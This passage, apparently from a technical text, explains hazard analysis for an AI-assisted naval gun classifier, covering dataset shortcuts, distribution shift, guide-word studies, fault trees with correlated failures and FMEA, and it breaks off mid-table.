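Finding such hazards can require knowledge that is in neither the data nor the model. In a medical project that Kroll and Berzins describe, developers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. One model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Asthma patients did better in the data because the hospitals admitted them at once, often to critical care, under a policy that the data did not record.

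If every friendly aircraft in the training recordings followed the ship's approach procedure, the classifier may depend on the approach path to identify friendly aircraft. A damaged friendly aircraft that flies straight in would lack that clue, and the same damage may have disabled its transponder. The recordings would look normal, but aircrew could warn the analysts about this hazard.

### Objectives that reward the wrong behaviour

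A loss that penalises every wrong label equally takes no account of danger. Developers can correct this by charging more for some errors than for others. The effect is easiest to see for a contact that can only be a hostile drone, with probability p, or a friendly aircraft, with probability 1 − p. Let C be the cost of calling a friendly aircraft hostile and D the cost of missing a drone. The label "hostile drone" then has the lower expected cost when

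p × D > (1 − p) × C

If C and D are equal, any probability above 50% is enough. If C is 99 times D, the probability must exceed 99%. The recordings do not contain the right ratio, so somebody has to choose it. A high value of C protects friendly aircraft but lets more drones reach the ship, where they may also kill people. The hazard analysis should therefore record the ratio, who chose it and why, and any assumption that the operator will catch the remaining errors.

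Functions trained by trial and error learn from rewards instead of labelled examples, and developers can get rewards wrong in less obvious ways. In Nagy and Sivapragasam's robot-delivery scenario, for example, the developers might reward only a small gap between the two arrival times. Two robots that arrived together an hour late would then receive the full reward, although the recipient had left. The analyst can usefully ask what the worst behaviour is that would still earn a high reward.

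### Contacts that fit no label

The gun's classifier has four labels, and the sea contains far more than four kinds of thing. Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each label and turn the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 1, −2, −3 and −3 give the first label about 92%. Scores of −9, −12, −13 and −13 give it the same 92%, because only the differences between the scores matter. The percentage therefore compares the labels with one another and doesn't measure how familiar the contact is. An unfamiliar contact can score low for every label, still be classified as "hostile drone, 92%", and pass a rule that lets the gun fire only above 90%.

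Kroll and Berzins distinguish closed-world tasks, where the possible answers have a natural limit, from open-world tasks, where they don't. Checking faces against a list of staff allowed into a building is a closed-world task, while identifying whatever approaches a warship is an open-world one, and the enemy has good reason to send something new. They point out that an image system will fail to recognise an adversary's new weapon or even flag it as new. Analysts can at least list known kinds of object for which the classifier has no proper label and test it on them, starting with those that carry people.

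### Changed surroundings

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers use to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a targeting system that engineers test on land in a temperate zone and the Navy then uses at sea in the tropics or near deserts. Dust clouds could be rare in the tests and common in service.

The effect follows from a simple sum. If p(c) is how often condition c occurs and e(c) is the error rate in that condition, then

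overall error rate = Σ p(c) × e(c)

A system might make errors on 1% of targets in clear air and 20% in dust. If dust is present in 5% of the tests, the system's overall error rate in testing is 1.95%. If dust is present 40% of the time in service, the rate rises to 8.6%, even though the system has not changed.

Like the weather, the classifier's error rates can change. If the enemy starts flying drones shaped like small civil aircraft, an image that once meant "civil craft" may now show a weapon. Kroll and Berzins call this change concept drift. To show how hard it is to anticipate, they use the example of hospital tools that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Some became less useful over time in the same hospital, and some that worked in one hospital did worse in another. Investigators suggested several causes, including differences in how staff made and recorded decisions.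 On a ship, an update to the radar's software could similarly make the classifier less accurate, even if no one changed the classifier.

Crews may not notice the drift, because in service they seldom learn whether the classifier was right. A contact that the gun shoots down sinks, and usually nobody confirms what it was. If the crew saves the engagement as a new example of a hostile drone, any mistake the classifier made enters its next training set.

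### Weak groups behind a good average

The same sum can hide a condition in which the system fails badly. In Kroll and Berzins's example, a system that identifies aircraft parts sees mostly aeroplane parts, so it could get every helicopter part wrong and still have a good average.

Their naval case is a surveillance system that looks for periscopes. The available images contain far more empty ocean than periscopes. If one scene in a thousand contained a periscope, a system that always reported empty ocean would be right 99.9% of the time but would never detect a periscope. The Navy can't collect many varied real images of enemy periscopes. Simulated images can fill the gap, but no one can ensure that they match what a ship will encounter in a future war.

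To find weak groups, engineers calculate the error rate for each group. They have to choose the groups themselves, because a data set has no single natural division. Even an algorithm that sorts recordings into clusters depends on its user's choice of what counts as similar, so Kroll and Berzins think people who know the subject probably have to choose the right groups. For the gun, sun angle, sea state and landing gear position might matter just as much as aircraft type, which is an obvious choice. A weak group also distorts the test statistics that engineers later use to estimate how likely a mishap is.

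### Inputs that an enemy has altered

All these causal factors can arise by accident, but an enemy can also cause wrong labels on purpose with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the network. Camouflage and decoys have long done something similar to human observers. But an adversarial example can be very close to an input that the network handles correctly, so engineers cannot assume that inputs resembling the training examples are safe.

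The training data need protection too. Kroll and Berzins note that evidence of data tampering is often hard to find, whereas a leak of secret data may become visible. They also warn that knowledge of a model helps an attacker find inputs that defeat it. Analysts should therefore list the capture of a gun or the theft of its weights as a causal factor, even though neither changes how the gun works.

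The 2021 project found no viable defence in the literature, but researchers may have developed one since. The hazard belongs on the list however good the defences are, because even a strong defence is a mitigation. Engineers record the mitigation against the hazard and then have to test it, preferably with opponents who know how it works.

### How one team sorted the failures

Five master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School produced a more conventional catalogue of hazards for AI aids in air and missile defence, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021). They divided an engagement into four functions (sense, communicate, engage and assess the kill) and listed what could go wrong in each. They then worked through three scenarios: a nuclear missile heading for the United States, a destroyer facing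 a swarm of drones, and an airfield under attack by bombers and cruise missiles.

The comparison across the scenarios covers 29 failure modes, sorted into four types. Many belong to more than one type, so the counts for the four types add up to more than 29.

| Failure type | What it covers | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | A system, or the link between two systems, fails to operate as it should | 19 |
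| AI/ML programming | An incorrect or unintended error in the AI's programming | 15 |
| Human-machine interaction | An error in how people use the system, including misplaced distrust | 8 |
| Adversarial attack | A direct attack or manipulation by the enemy | 2 |

In the destroyer scenario, the AI has observed several drone swarms that did no harm and probably only watched the ship. When a smaller swarm arrives, the AI judges its intent by the earlier swarms' behaviour and doesn't recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack. Cruz and colleagues traced two mishaps from this scenario: the successful attack and the opposite error of firing on harmless drones. They also considered that an enemy might deliberately give the AI a false impression.

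The nine failure modes for the destroyer include outdated data on enemy tactics, meaningless patterns, and the loss or overwriting of training data. These overlap with the origins above, but none specifically covers wrong labels, objects without a category, or poor performance on one group hidden by a good average. All of those would probably go under "AI/ML programming", which is too broad to show an engineer what to fix. For example, it includes both a mislabelled helicopter, which needs a new label, and a badly chosen penalty for errors, which needs a decision about acceptable losses.

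The breadth of that type also affects the proposed remedies. The team rated meaningless patterns a high risk and recommended "proper programming and updates" as the best mitigation, along with a study of how friendly forces behave. The study could expose a bad stand-in, but proper programming would help less, because no programmer wrote the pattern. The team considered the risks of such hypothetical systems unquantifiable, so its ratings are judgements based on the experience of its five members. The small number of adversarial entries reflects the three scenarios the team chose and is not a forecast of how often enemies will attack such systems.

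The capstone belonged to a wider project at the school. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (2021), the project's leaders, Johnson, Miller and colleagues, gave three reasons to expect new hazards from AI in weapons decisions: the systems are complex and adaptive, they depend on representative and uncorrupted data, and they require people and machines to work together with appropriate trust. The example gun's classifier doesn't adapt in service because its weights are fixed, so most of its new hazards come from the data. Johnson and colleagues also expect the root causes to be hard to detect and predict, which is a good reason to search for them methodically.

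### Checklists and questions

The simplest method is a checklist. Kroll and Berzins begin one for data, with questions about which sensor collected it, how the developers defined the categories, how they handled missing values, who labelled the data and how soon it will be out of date. For the gun, asking about the labels would quickly reveal the transponder shortcut if the person answering knew about it.

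Checklists work well in other safety-critical fields. But when Kroll and Berzins wrote, AI had no accepted set of baseline tasks, even in aviation, so nobody could say what a complete checklist would contain. They regarded most tools for managing AI risk as untested hypotheses and wanted researchers to measure how well the tools identify failures.

Nagy and Sivapragasam propose a more detailed procedure for the SSHA. Engineers add a column called "Focus" to the table of analysis and test tasks, and under each focus they put questions to the developers. One focus is the interface through which data reach the learned function, such as a message from a sensor or a query to a database. For each interface, the engineers ask six questions, in substance these:

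1. Would corruption of this interface create variations that the function needs more training to handle?
2. If so, would the training data have to become significantly more complex, or come from different sources?
3. Will the developers consider these variations when they choose the best algorithm?
4. Will the function need significantly more training examples?
5. Will it be difficult to find or create enough examples of the corruption?
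6. Is there confidence that those examples represent its real effects?

On the example gun, the radar sends each contact's speed to the classifier. If a message gets lost, the receiving program fills in a zero. The developers made their recordings on a shore range with reliable cables, so the classifier has never been given a fast aircraft with a recorded speed of zero, and the answer to the first question is yes. The developers can easily create examples by blanking out the speed in copies of old recordings. The sixth question is harder because messages at sea might get lost in bursts when the radar is tracking many contacts, and random blanking would not reproduce that. By this point someone may suggest a better remedy, such as having ordinary code withhold any contact with a missing speed from the gun, since engineers can write and test that rule in the usual way.

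The other focus is where the training data come from. Nagy and Sivapragasam describe three cases: developers assemble the data from several sources, a single source supplies everything together, or the two are mixed. In each case, the training input has to match what the function will receive in service. The gun gets positions from the radar and pictures from a camera. If the shore range recorded both on one synchronised device, but the ship's camera lags half a second behind the radar, the classifier may receive a picture of one contact with the position of another.

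They add questions about coverage, such as how many configurations of the mission exist and how many appear in the training data. Another question is whether anyone has defined what counts as bad input. Engineers can ask these questions without understanding a network's mathematics, and the developers have to give specific answers.

The evidence for the procedure is thin, however. The team demonstrated it on only one function of its fictional mission planner, a classifier with 17 input attributes and five categories, and did not compare how many hazards engineers find with and without the questions. The six interface questions also cover only corrupted data, so they would miss the allied helicopter, whose sensor data arrive intact but whose label was wrong from the start.

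### Guide words

A guide-word study helps a team consider departures from normal that it would otherwise miss. The best-known form, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), came from the chemical industry. The team combines one property of a process, such as the flow in a pipe, with a fixed set of words to get deviations such as "no flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow". It then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. Researchers have adapted the method for computer vision (CV-HAZOP) and for systems with learned components (HILLS).

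A team can apply the words to both the gun classifier's training examples and the contacts it classifies in service. Applying five words gives these entries.

| Guide word | Departure from what the designers intended | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No recordings of friendly helicopters hovering | The recording flights included only normal approaches | The classifier labels a hovering helicopter "hostile drone" |
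| Less | Less detail in the picture than in the recordings | Salt on the camera window | A friendly aircraft becomes a small blur that resembles a drone |
| Reverse | A friendly aircraft carries a hostile label in the training data | The developers used transponder replies as a shortcut | Both the classifier and the transponder check fail on that type of aircraft |
| As well as | One contact contains a drone and also a friendly fighter chasing it | The radar cannot separate two close objects | The label is correct for the drone, and the gun fires at both |
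| Other than | The contact is something other than the four labelled kinds | A pilot has ejected and is coming down by parachute | The classifier may label the pilot "hostile drone" |

The team could also find the entries for "no" and "reverse" by examining the data. The chased drone is harder to find that way, because the recordings may be excellent and the label may even be true. The designers assumed that each contact is a single object, and "as well as" prompts the team to question that assumption. The parachute example falls outside the mishap the team set out to study, which was firing on a friendly aircraft. The team must return to the preliminary hazard list to add a new mishap, so the work on causes can also improve the earlier steps.

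The method needs time and the right people. Seven guide words and twelve input properties give 84 combinations for a single function, and many of them reveal no hazard. A tired team will start marking combinations "not credible" without considering them properly. The guide word "other than" also doesn't identify specific objects, so someone on the team has to think of the parachute. A team of only software engineers will probably think of different objects from a team that includes a pilot and a gunner.

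### How to judge whether the list is complete

One measure is coverage. The team lists the conditions it considers relevant, such as visibility, sea state and aircraft type, and checks which combinations are missing from the analysis or the recordings. Ten conditions with four settings each give more than a million combinations, so the team can usually cover only pairs or selected groups. The check also misses any condition that nobody listed.

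Two teams working separately can provide a rough estimate of what both have missed. If one team finds 30 causal factors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the teams have found 36 factors, so about four remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals. The calculation assumes that all the factors are equally easy to find and that finding one does not depend on which team is looking. Neither assumption is likely to be true here. Two teams with the same training will find the same obvious factors and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. A small overlap is more informative, because it means that many factors have probably not been found yet.

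Sea trials offer a harder test of the team's list of hazard causes. The team finalizes the list before a trial, then counts how many of the classifier's surprising errors have a cause already on it. This is close to the evaluation that Kroll and Berzins asked for, and it could show whether guide words are worth the effort. However, trials rarely include battle damage or an enemy who is trying to win, so a good result is only weak evidence that the list covers the causes that matter in wartime.

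No list is guaranteed to be complete, because there is no fixed number of situations at sea and an enemy will look for one that the designers left out. Kroll and Berzins therefore recommend that the larger system detect failures of its AI components and have backups for them. For the example gun, analysts can add a row for a contact unlike anything on their list, but the protection in that row must not depend on recognising the contact. A programmed block on firing into the ship's own flight paths would meet this requirement, because it works the same way whatever is flying there. It would not protect a pilot who parachutes down outside those paths.

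## Building a fault tree when one branch is a trained model

Engineers use a fault tree to trace a mishap back to its causes and work out which of them have to occur together before the gun fires on a friendly aircraft. A list of causal factors does not show these combinations. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 and Boeing later developed it for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle fault trees. *PFL* (2023), a paper on a logic for querying fault trees, mentions that US aviation and nuclear regulators require them.

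### Gates, cut sets and probabilities

Engineers write the mishap at the top of the diagram as the top event and connect it to its causes through gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the inputs occurs. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Each branch ends in basic events, which the engineers do not break down any further. A small tree for the example gun looks like this:

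- The gun fires on a friendly aircraft (OR)
  - An electrical fault fires the gun without a command
  - The gun fires on a command (AND)
    - The classifier labels the aircraft "hostile drone"
    - No valid reply blocks the gun (OR)
      - The aircraft's transponder is damaged
      - The ship's receiver has failed
    - The operator does not veto (OR)
      - The operator is busy with another contact
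      - The display has frozen

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one were removed. This tree has five. One is the electrical fault alone, and each of the other four combines the wrong label with one reason for the missing reply and one reason for the missing veto. Engineers usually look at single-event sets first, because nothing else has to go wrong.

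If the receiver and the display share a power supply, a power loss removes both the reply and the veto, so a wrong label plus a power loss is enough to cause the mishap. Fault trees handle this well if the analyst knows about the shared supply and enters it as the same basic event in both branches.

To calculate the probability of the top event, engineers work upwards from the basic events. For two independent events with probabilities p and q, the rules are

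AND gate: p × q

OR gate: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), or roughly p + q when both are small

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If they aren't independent, the probability at an AND gate is the probability of one event multiplied by the probability of the other *given the first*, which may be far higher than the other's overall probability.

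### How engineers enter ordinary software

The method suits parts that wear out or break. A manufacturer can test thousands of receivers and estimate how often one fails. Code doesn't wear out, and a bug in the transponder check produces the same wrong result every time the same input arrives.

Recommended practice in civil aviation leaves errors in conventional software out of the fault tree and assigns failure probabilities only to hardware, as Pai (2025) describes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. For software, developers follow a more rigorous process when an error could have worse consequences. The Department of Defense's control categories serve a similar purpose. An engineer can still draw a software error as a basic event without a probability, so that it appears in the cut sets and someone can trace it to the code.

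Testing can't easily supply the missing failure probability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, even when a system runs several separately written programs as a precaution. Fault trees that included such software therefore lacked this probability long before any of their branches were trained models.

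### An error without a broken part

The gun's classifier can give a wrong label without malfunctioning, so engineers have no failed part to write at the end of its branch. This gap is harder to ignore with a learned function because the function's errors are frequent enough to matter.

Pai found that an earlier fault tree for an aircraft emergency braking system wrongly treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. The system uses a neural network to look for "No Entry" signs beside runways, so a pilot can also get no alert when all the equipment is available but the network has missed the sign.

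Pai argues that engineers can still assign a probability to the wrong output. For a network with fixed weights, it is

P(failure) = Σₓ w(x) × P(x)

where P(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. This is the earlier sum over dust and clear air, taken down to single inputs. All the chance is in P(x), since the network always gives the same answer to the same picture. A failure rate of one in a thousand is therefore a joint property of the network and of the places where the Navy sends the ship.

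The basic event also needs careful wording, because a wrong label on one picture may do no harm if the next ten are right. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) defines a safety-related failure as a wrong output that later processing does not compensate for and that can therefore lead to an unsafe action. For the gun, that would be a wrong label that lasts long enough for the gun to act on it.

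Once engineers have defined the event and assigned it a rate, they can add the classifier to the tree like any other component. Problems arise when they multiply its rate by the rates of other components.

### How one in a million becomes seven in a hundred thousand

Take a friendly encounter to mean one friendly aircraft coming within the gun's reach. Averaged over all such encounters, the classifier gives the wrong label in 0.001 of them, the transponder check fails to block the gun in 0.01, and the operator fails to veto in 0.1. These rates are invented, and the electrical fault is left aside. If the three failures are independent, the AND gate gives

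0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of encounters occur in a bad condition, where an attack is under way and a damaged aircraft is returning low and off its usual path. The damage changes how the aircraft looks to the classifier and may have disabled its transponder, and the operator has a dozen other contacts to watch.

| | Ordinary encounters (95%) | Bad condition (5%) | Average |
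|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier gives the wrong label | 0.0001 | 0.0181 | 0.001 |
| Transponder check fails to block | 0.00526 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Operator fails to veto | 0.0632 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All three, if independent within the column | 0.000000033 | 0.001448 | 0.000072 |

The three average rates have not changed, but the probability that all three fail is now about 7.2 in 100,000, some 72 times higher. In the bad condition, the classifier fails at 18.1 times its average rate, the transponder check at 10 times and the operator at 8 times. Multiplying these gives 1,448, and since the bad condition makes up 5% of encounters, the overall probability rises by a factor of about 72.

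A test team that measured each protection separately would get the same three averages whether the true probability of all three failing together was one in a million or 72 times that. The averages show only that this probability is between zero and one in a thousand, because all three failures cannot occur together more often than the rarest of them.

This can happen even when the failures are only weakly linked. A correlation of 0 means that two protections' failures have no linear relationship, and 1 means that the two always fail together. In the table, the correlations between pairs of protections are only about 0.03 to 0.11, so an engineer who measured them might well report that the protections were practically independent.

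Almost all the joint failures occur in the bad condition, so improving the classifier there reduces the mishap probability most. Halving its errors in that condition halves the mishap probability, while halving its errors in ordinary encounters improves its average error rate by about 5% and barely changes the mishap probability.

The other two protections still stop about 93% of the classifier's wrong labels from leading to a shot. A fault tree that assumed independent failures would give 99.9%, and the official who signs for the remaining risk would be relying on that figure.

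### How often errors coincide

The best-known evidence concerns ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, two programs should rarely be wrong on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the mistakes are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

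Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, while their individual failure rates imply about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and a preliminary analysis found that the common faults occurred at both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them.

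Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the problem they tested, and their longest program had only about a thousand lines. They claim only that calculations based on independence can overstate the benefit of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless. Later work supports both points. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that a few categories of fault caused most of the coinciding failures, and that Hatton later found useful gains from multiple versions even without independence.

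Separately trained networks appear to share errors at least as readily. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small networks to recognise either handwritten letters or everyday objects in photographs, varying the training data, the architecture and the starting weights (*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, 2021). The correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using different training data lowered it, from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters, but changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

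For two networks with the same small error rate p and correlation ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximate probability that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) ≈ ρp + p²

An engineer might propose a second classifier for the gun, also with an error rate of 0.001, and let the gun fire only if both classify the target as a hostile drone. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one encounter in a million. With a correlation of 0.58, both would be wrong in about one in 1,700, which is less than twice as good as one classifier. The measured networks were wrong on roughly 10% to 34% of their test images, so networks that are wrong once in a thousand may not have exactly this correlation. Some images may also be ambiguous to anyone, which would raise the correlation.

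The researchers also tried to reduce the correlation. A special training objective could bring the average down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a rough imitation of different sensors, worked better, but the networks were still far from independent. This gives some support to pairing the gun's camera with its radar instead of buying a second camera network, though real sensors differ far more than two views of a digit.

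More recent measurements on language models also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard, and every pair agreed on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. The errors of more accurate models were more correlated. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, although weaker models outvoting the best one could also contribute.

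Shared errors appear among student programmers, small image networks and large language models, although answering legal questions is very different from telling drones from aircraft. It is therefore reasonable to presume that two learned functions processing the same scene will share errors until someone shows otherwise.

To get the full benefit of two redundant networks, the correlation between their errors has to be about as small as each network's error rate. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is this low takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which engineers hoped to avoid by using redundancy.

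### Repairing the AND gate

The most direct repair is to give each operating condition its own branch. Under the top event, the engineers draw one AND gate for ordinary encounters and one for the bad condition, and join them with an OR gate. If p(c) is how often condition c occurs, and l, t and v are the failure rates of the label, the transponder check and the veto in that condition, then

P(mishap) = Σ p(c) × l(c) × t(c) × v(c)

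This is how the table above produces 7.2 in 100,000. The engineers need a list of conditions that don't overlap, the share of encounters in each, and three rates per condition instead of three in total. The rates for the bad condition matter most, but they are the hardest to get because few recordings show damaged aircraft.

Within each branch, the engineers again assume that wrong labels and missing replies are independent. Suppose that in the bad condition both occur only in the half of encounters where the damage is on the side facing the ship. The probability of a mishap then doubles to about 14 in 100,000, although every figure in the table stays the same. Engineers can split the conditions further, but each split leaves fewer recordings for estimating each rate.

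An ordinary fault tree can exactly represent a shared cause that makes two protections fail outright. The allied helicopter with the silent transponder and the mislabelled recordings is one example. The engineers enter "a helicopter of this type approaches" as the same basic event under both the classifier and the transponder check. If it accounts for one friendly encounter in 2,000 and the operator still misses one veto in ten, this cut set alone contributes a probability of 5 in 100,000 per friendly encounter. To add the event, the engineers need only its frequency, but they must already know about the helicopter.

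For hardware, engineers also allow for common causes they cannot name, for example by assuming that a fixed fraction of pump failures will disable the backup pump too. Long service records of similar pumps can support that fraction. A new classifier has no comparable record, and the gun's three protections are too different from one another for a single fraction to mean much.

A further approach is to measure each protection on the cases that the previous one got wrong. For the gun, the calculation becomes

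0.001 × 0.091 × 0.80 ≈ 0.000072

The transponder check fails in 9.1% of the encounters where the classifier has failed, compared with 1% overall, and the operator misses 80% of the cases that get past both. Engineers can find these rates without identifying the bad condition by collecting recordings in which the classifier was wrong, complete with the transponder replies, and replaying them to operators under a realistic workload. This is difficult because the classifier and the transponder check fail together only about once in 11,000 friendly encounters.

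Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, also treats AI as a dependent failure mode and proposes recording failure probabilities separately for each range of an input, such as a sensor's temperature reading. The paper's table is a blank template, so it shows the format of the data, but not that anyone can collect enough of it.

### Bayesian networks

Separate branches become unwieldy when several conditions matter at once. Four conditions with three settings each produce 81 combinations, and each combination would need its own AND gate. In a Bayesian network, engineers draw each condition and protection once and add arrows from causes to effects. Every item has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes. If each of the gun's three protections depends on only two of the four conditions, each protection's table has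 nine rows, and the three tables have 27 rows in total.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, modelled the same car perception system as a fault tree and as a causal Bayesian network. The system has two sensors, each with its own recognition software, and normally misses an object only if both sensors miss it. One sensor is worse at detecting small or partly hidden objects, and the other is worse in dense traffic and at a distance. The fault tree has to treat these four conditions as independent, whereas in the network dense traffic also makes objects more likely to be hidden, so it affects both sensors.

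The probabilities are invented, and at these values the dependence between the sensors' misses hardly changes the total. Both sensors miss an object 1.93 times in 10,000, compared with 1.83 if their misses were independent. The dependence changes the advice to designers much more, moving hidden objects from third to first when the four conditions are ranked by how sensitive the overall failure rate is to each. In the fault tree, preventing dense traffic would eliminate missed objects, whereas in the network, where the gates are also slightly imperfect, it would reduce them by a factor of 3.6.

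In these made-up examples, dependence raised the gun's joint probability 72-fold and the car's by about 6%. Its effect can be very large or very small, and an analyst cannot tell which from the shape of the diagram.

Gansch and colleagues also warn against using the network merely to summarise the data. In another invented example, a camera system misses 5.5% of objects. It misses fewer in brighter scenes, but only because those tend to occur in sunny weather. An engineer who relied on this correlation and brightened every picture would raise the misses to 5.66%, whereas adjusting towards medium brightness reduces them to 5.39%. To find this out, the engineers have to draw the network's arrows from cause to effect, and data alone may not show which is which. The same applies to the gun's developers if they plan to clean up the camera's pictures.

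Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to fill the tables from data. They have not yet tried the method on a real system. It is a promising way to organise knowledge, but engineers must first obtain that knowledge.

### A published tree with a learned basic event

The fault tree in Pai's paper on the runway sign detector puts a learned component where a hardware failure would normally be. Pai acknowledges that this departs from recommended practice. Pai uses the tree to work down from an acceptable probability of a faulty alert, giving each component a share of it. The sign detector is allowed to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

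The detector gets 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches a sign and must recognise the sign in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of pictures, and the misses are independent, seven or more misses occur about once in 20,000 approaches, which comfortably meets the target.

The misses are not independent, because successive pictures show the same sign in the same light. In the worst case, the network recognises nine signs in ten perfectly and misses every picture of the tenth. It still misses 10% of pictures, but it now fails on one approach in ten. Pai acknowledges this and says the calculation serves only to set requirements, and that engineers must then verify the detector on realistic sequences of pictures. This is fair as long as engineers test the requirement for whole approaches, since a detector could meet the per-picture requirement and still be dangerous.

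### What the tree is still good for

Engineers can apply the same distinction to the gun. They can draw the tree early, look for single-event cut sets and set a target for each protection without claiming that the protections fail independently. For every AND gate, they should also ask what could defeat all its inputs at once. In the gun's tree, the answers include the damaged aircraft, the shared power supply and the allied helicopter. They should ask the same question about the human input, since Kroll and Berzins note that people supervising automation are often ineffective for reasons such as alarm fatigue and confusing interfaces.

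The tree is also useful for comparing designs. Suppose the engineers add the programmed block on firing into the ship's own flight paths, and it covers 90% of friendly encounters. Multiplying by the remaining 10% reduces the mishap probability tenfold, to 7 in a million. But a damaged aircraft may fly straight home, outside those paths. If the block misses 80% of encounters in the bad condition, the probability falls by only a fifth, to 58 in a million. Before paying for the block, the engineers should ask pilots where they would fly with a damaged aircraft.

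## Failure modes and effects analysis of a trained model

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start from the weapon's parts and trace each way a part can fail, called a failure mode, forwards to its effect on the whole weapon. They record each failure mode in its own row of a table. Engineers build a fault tree backwards from one mishap, so they can overlook faults that lead only to other mishaps.

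### A switch and a piece of code

Suppose the example gun has a switch on its loading door that cuts the firing circuit while the door is open. The switch is the item being analyzed, and it has two main failure modes. Its contacts can stay closed when the door opens, perhaps because a surge has welded them together, and the gun can then fire while a sailor is loading it. Or the contacts can stay open when the door shuts, perhaps because of corrosion, and the gun then can't fire at a drone. Engineers also record how each failure could be detected. A crew that tests the circuit with the door open before each watch would find welded contacts.

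Many industries then score each row. In the usual procedure, which *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out, engineers rate the severity of the effect (S), how likely the failure is to occur (O) and how hard it is to detect (D). They multiply the three to get a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

Each score commonly runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, whereas in MIL-STD-882E category 1 is the most severe. Welded contacts might score 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which multiply to 120. If a built-in test lowers the detection score to 2, the product falls to 40. Engineers usually deal with the failure modes with the highest products first.

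For software, the items are functions instead of parts. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Bombarda, Conti and colleagues, 2025), an account of work on an e-bike, describes this functional FMEA as a standard technique for software-controlled machines. For the gun, one row would cover a transponder check that fails to block the gun when a valid reply arrives. The cause might be a time limit that the programmer set too short, so that the code discards slow replies. Engineers can test the check with delayed replies, lengthen the limit, and rerun the old tests to see whether anything else has changed.

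The occurrence score is already doubtful here. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware techniques such as FMEA assume random failures at rates engineers have measured, and that treating software failures as random does little to uncover the design faults that matter. The rest of the row still works for the transponder check because engineers can name the fault and correct it.

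### Where the method breaks down

Engineers can't analyze the gun's classifier by listing its weights and layers, as they would list the parts of the switch. A row such as "weight 412,007 is too high" is meaningless because no requirement gives the right value for that weight. The exception is a memory fault that changes a weight after installation, which engineers can find by comparing the stored file with the original. The analysis should list that fault under the memory rather than the model.

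A second problem is that the usual definition of "failure" can exclude harmful outputs. Khlaaf uses the definition from an international standard, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or can't perform it within specified limits. If the gun's requirement allows a wrong label in one friendly encounter in a thousand, a classifier with that error rate hasn't failed by this definition, even when a wrong label causes the gun to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Analysts therefore have to list harmful outputs whether or not they count as failures.

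Repairs are also harder to confine to one row of the table. If the classifier mislabels hovering helicopters, the developers can add recordings of them and retrain it. Retraining adjusts weights that affect every kind of contact, so the new classifier may label the helicopters correctly but start labelling some hovering drones "friendly aircraft". The engineers can't close the helicopter row until they have repeated the tests for the other rows.

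Engineers have adapted FMEA so that they don't have to divide the network into components. In an output analysis, they treat the whole model as one item and list the ways its output can be wrong. In a process analysis, they examine the steps used to produce the model.

### Listing the wrong outputs

An output analysis of the gun's classifier could start with six failure modes.

| Failure mode | Example | Possible effect |
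|---|---|---|
| Missed contact | Labels a drone "clutter" | The gun holds its fire and the drone reaches the ship |
| False contact | Labels a wave "hostile drone" | The gun fires at nothing and may hit something behind it |
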